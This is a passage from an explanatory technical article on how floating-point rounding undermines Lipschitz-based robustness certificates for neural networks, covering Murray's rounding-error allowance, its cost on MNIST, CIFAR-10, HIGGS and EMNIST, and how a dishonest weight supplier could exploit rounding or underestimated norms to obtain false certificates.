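Adding 1 to a number x shows how rounding can break a Lipschitz bound. In exact arithmetic, the result changes by exactly as much as x does, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. In single precision, the next representable number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. If x is 2⁻²⁴, the sum is halfway between these two and rounds down to 1. If x is the next representable number above 2⁻²⁴, the sum rounds up to 1 + 2⁻²³. The input changes by 2⁻⁴⁷ and the output by 2⁻²³, about 17 million (2²⁴) times as much. A Lipschitz bound large enough to cover such jumps would make every certified radius too small to be useful.

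Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz bound of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. His check certifies x at radius ε if, for every rival class i,

computed margin over i > ε · Lij + E(x) + E(ball).

E(x) is an upper limit on the rounding error in the margin at x, and E(ball) is an upper limit on that error at any input x′ within distance ε of x. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin minus E(x). Moving from x to x′ lowers the exact margin by at most ε · Lij. The computed margin at x′ is at least the exact margin there minus E(ball). If the check passes, the computed margin at x is larger than these three amounts combined, so the computed margin at x′ is positive and the computer predicts the same class there as at x.

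To find the two allowances, the program works forward through the network with two numbers. One of them, r, is an upper limit on the length of the exact vector at that point. The other, D, is an upper limit on how far the computed vector can be from the exact one. For E(ball), r starts at ‖x‖ + ε and D at 0. Leaving out smaller terms, a layer with n inputs, weight matrix W and bias b updates them as follows:

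D → σ1(W) · D + n · 2⁻²⁴ · σ1(|W|) · r

r → σ1(W) · r + ‖b‖

The first term in D is the error from earlier layers, which W can amplify, and the second is the new rounding error. |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. It appears because rounding errors depend on the size of the products in a sum, and the errors may not cancel even when the products do. The program also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

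Both updates use spectral norms, so a norm from power iteration could make both the Lipschitz bound and the allowance for rounding too small. Correct norm bounds are therefore still necessary.

Large biases affect this check. In the altered MNIST network, ‖b‖ in the last hidden layer is about 11 million, which makes r, and therefore the allowance for rounding in the output layer, very large. Murray's certifier issued no certificates for the three altered networks at the standard radii. It also rejected every false certificate from his first search.

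### The cost of the error term

Requiring a larger margin means that fewer inputs are certified. Murray measured this reduction on the three networks above and on three others, trained on HIGGS and two versions of EMNIST. HIGGS contains particle physics measurements in two classes, and the EMNIST versions contain handwritten letters and digits in 62 and 47 classes. The table gives the share of test inputs certified in single precision.

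| Test set | Exact-arithmetic check | With the error term | With measurements added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from its inputs, which are long relative to the radius. Network size doesn't explain it, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one point. The allowance for rounding grows with the length of the input vector, while ε · Lij grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 29, or 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the allowance is slightly larger than ε · Lij on CIFAR-10, so the check requires about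 twice the margin it would need without the allowance. On EMNIST, the allowance adds about 8%.

Width also matters. On HIGGS, increasing the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points.

Much of the allowance is unnecessary because it assumes the worst rounding in every layer. Before deployment, a user can also run the network on the same input in double precision. The distance between the two results at the last hidden layer, plus a tiny allowance for double precision's own errors, replaces the worst-case D at x. The user can't measure this distance for every input within ε, but the same run gives the actual lengths of the vectors inside the network. The user can add the most that a change of size ε could contribute to these lengths, which gives smaller values of r that hold for the whole ball.

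On CIFAR-10, the measurements restored about half of the lost certificates and raised the VRA from 17.0% to 27.5%, compared with 36.0% for the exact-arithmetic check. They increased the time per image from about 6 to 14 milliseconds on a laptop. In half precision, the method certified nothing. Running the network itself in double precision would avoid losing certificates, since the error term then removed none on any of the six test sets.

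Other verifiers that account for rounding can lose far more VRA. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, which tracks a range for each neuron. ERAN's single-precision mode had a VRA of at most 0.02% on four of the five image networks, even though it certified robustness to a smaller set of changes to each image.

Murray's guarantee covers dense networks whose activation functions, such as ReLU, introduce no rounding error. It also assumes standard rounding, so it doesn't cover TensorFlow's replacement of tiny results with zero. He extended the theory to that case, with negligible loss in single precision, but has not had the extension checked by computer. The guarantee may still not cover special hardware routines that combine or reorder operations in other ways.

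### Compared with an underestimated norm

For an ordinary network in single precision, even a small underestimate of the norms matters far more than rounding error. If the product of the norms is 1% too low, a certified radius of 0.3 is too large by about 0.003. This excess is about 1,500 times the largest radius at which Murray found a false certificate for such a network. The comparison is rough because he didn't search for the largest such radius, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion is unlikely to change.

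On CIFAR-10, replacing GloRo's power iteration with proven bounds lowered the share of certified inputs by 0.30 percentage points, while the error term lowered it by 27.2. The larger drop measures how cautious the error term is and gives little indication of how many certificates were false. Murray's search at the standard radius had found no false certificates.

A dishonest supplier can use either problem to produce false certificates for ordinary test images. Tobler and colleagues' rescaled MNIST network had at least 8,682 false certificates, and Murray's biased one had 24. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the rescaled network had no robust training, the radius was five times larger and the attack relied on a bug in GloRo. Still, there is a limit to how far a supplier can exploit rounding. Rounding errors affect the network's own scores, so large enough errors also make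 it misclassify unaltered images, whereas a norm that is too low doesn't change any predictions.

A user who trusts the supplier of the weights and runs the network in single precision therefore gains most by correcting the norms. If the supplier is untrusted, the user also needs the error term, because the exact-arithmetic check does not limit the rounding errors.
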